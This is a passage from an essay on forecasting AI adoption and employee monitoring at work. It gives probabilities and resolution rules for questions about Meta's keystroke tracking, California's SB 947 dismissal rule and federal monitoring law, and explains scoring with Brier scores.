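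Traders in the market leaned higher than the experts. They put a 38 per cent chance on the range from 5 to 10 per cent, which includes the experts' figure for 2027, about 46 per cent on 10 per cent or more, and only 14 per cent on anything below 5 per cent. A market this small is weak evidence, but it shows that some people thought the experts' figure was too low.

Neither forecast measures intrusion. An office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot counts as assisted by AI even if nobody monitors the work, while a warehouse worker whose movements software scores may not count. Rapid growth in assistance could still make monitoring easier, since an AI assistant can record what people ask it and how long they take.

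RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a crowd estimate from early December 2025 that gave a 1 per cent chance of the US federal government enacting a law substantively regulating AI before 1 January 2026. The figure was low partly because fewer than four weeks remained. It also covered only the federal government, so it was not a general forecast about American lawmakers. Within ten months, California's governor had signed four laws on AI and monitoring at work.

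Past forecasts about technology and work give reason to doubt both alarming and dismissive predictions. Weatherburn reports that estimates of the share of jobs at high risk from digital technology ranged from 10 to 47 per cent. He advises readers to be sceptical of alarming projections, which he says rarely come true. Conor D'Arcy of the Resolution Foundation, the British research organisation that published the work, adds in a foreword that people can also be too dismissive, like those who thought the internet would have only niche commercial uses.

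Weatherburn's account of a 1996 report by two Morgan Stanley analysts, Mary Meeker and Chris DePuy, suggests that broad trends are easier to forecast than the success of particular companies. The analysts expected nearly all PC users to have email within a decade, and they were right about the general growth of the internet, but they did less well at choosing which companies to back. Similarly, it is easier to predict that monitoring software will become more common than whether one employer will still be using a particular system in two years.

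### Questions to forecast and score

A forecast needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. The panel's question about work hours, for example, uses a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study chosen by experts, as its source. Even careful forecasters can get the wording wrong. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an error involving a question it had framed as a prediction about other people's judgements.

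Three further questions would test the claim that objections do not last. The probabilities are judgements as of December 2026.

| Question | Counts as "yes" if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On 30 April 2028, will Meta be recording its US employees' keystrokes or mouse movements to train AI without letting them decline? | Meta confirms it, or two news organisations report it from internal documents. If nobody reports a change, the last confirmed status stands. | 12% |
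| On 1 July 2029, will California still forbid private employers to dismiss staff solely on the basis of an automated system's output? | The rule in SB 947, or a stricter one, is in force, and no court order or federal law generally prevents its enforcement. | 80% |
| By 31 December 2028, will a new federal law restrict how private employers monitor staff electronically or use software to discipline them? | The law has been enacted and places a duty on private employers in general. Laws that only cover government bodies or only override state rules do not count. | 5% |

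The estimate for Meta, about 12 per cent, is the product of two guesses. There is perhaps an even chance that the company will be running the programme again by April 2028. If it is, the chance that taking part will be compulsory is perhaps one in four, since Meta indicated that any revival would be optional. The programme was still on hold two months after the halt, according to Business Standard, and the employees who opposed it had demanded that Meta scrap it "entirely, immediately, forever". The estimate should rise sharply if Meta announces that tracking will resume, but it should fall almost to zero if tracking resumes and employees have a real right to refuse.

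California's rule on dismissals has a good chance of surviving because it costs employers little, like most of the limits that have lasted since the 1980s. Most of the 20 per cent risk is that federal politicians, who have already tried to override state AI laws, will succeed. The estimate for a federal restriction is low because such bills have repeatedly failed in Congress. The two forecasts are linked, since Congress could pass a weak national rule that also overrides California's.

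Forecasters can then compare their results using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. If Meta is not running compulsory tracking on the chosen date, someone who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 12 per cent scores about 0.01.

The outcome of one programme can still be luck, so a fair test needs a list of programmes. About twenty would be enough to distinguish the two rates used earlier. The chance that employers drop the intrusive part of at least five of the twenty is about 85 per cent if they drop it one time in three, but only about 4 per cent if they drop it one time in ten. Whoever draws up the list should choose the programmes when employers announce them, before any protest or leak, so that programmes that get no further attention count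 as much as Meta's.
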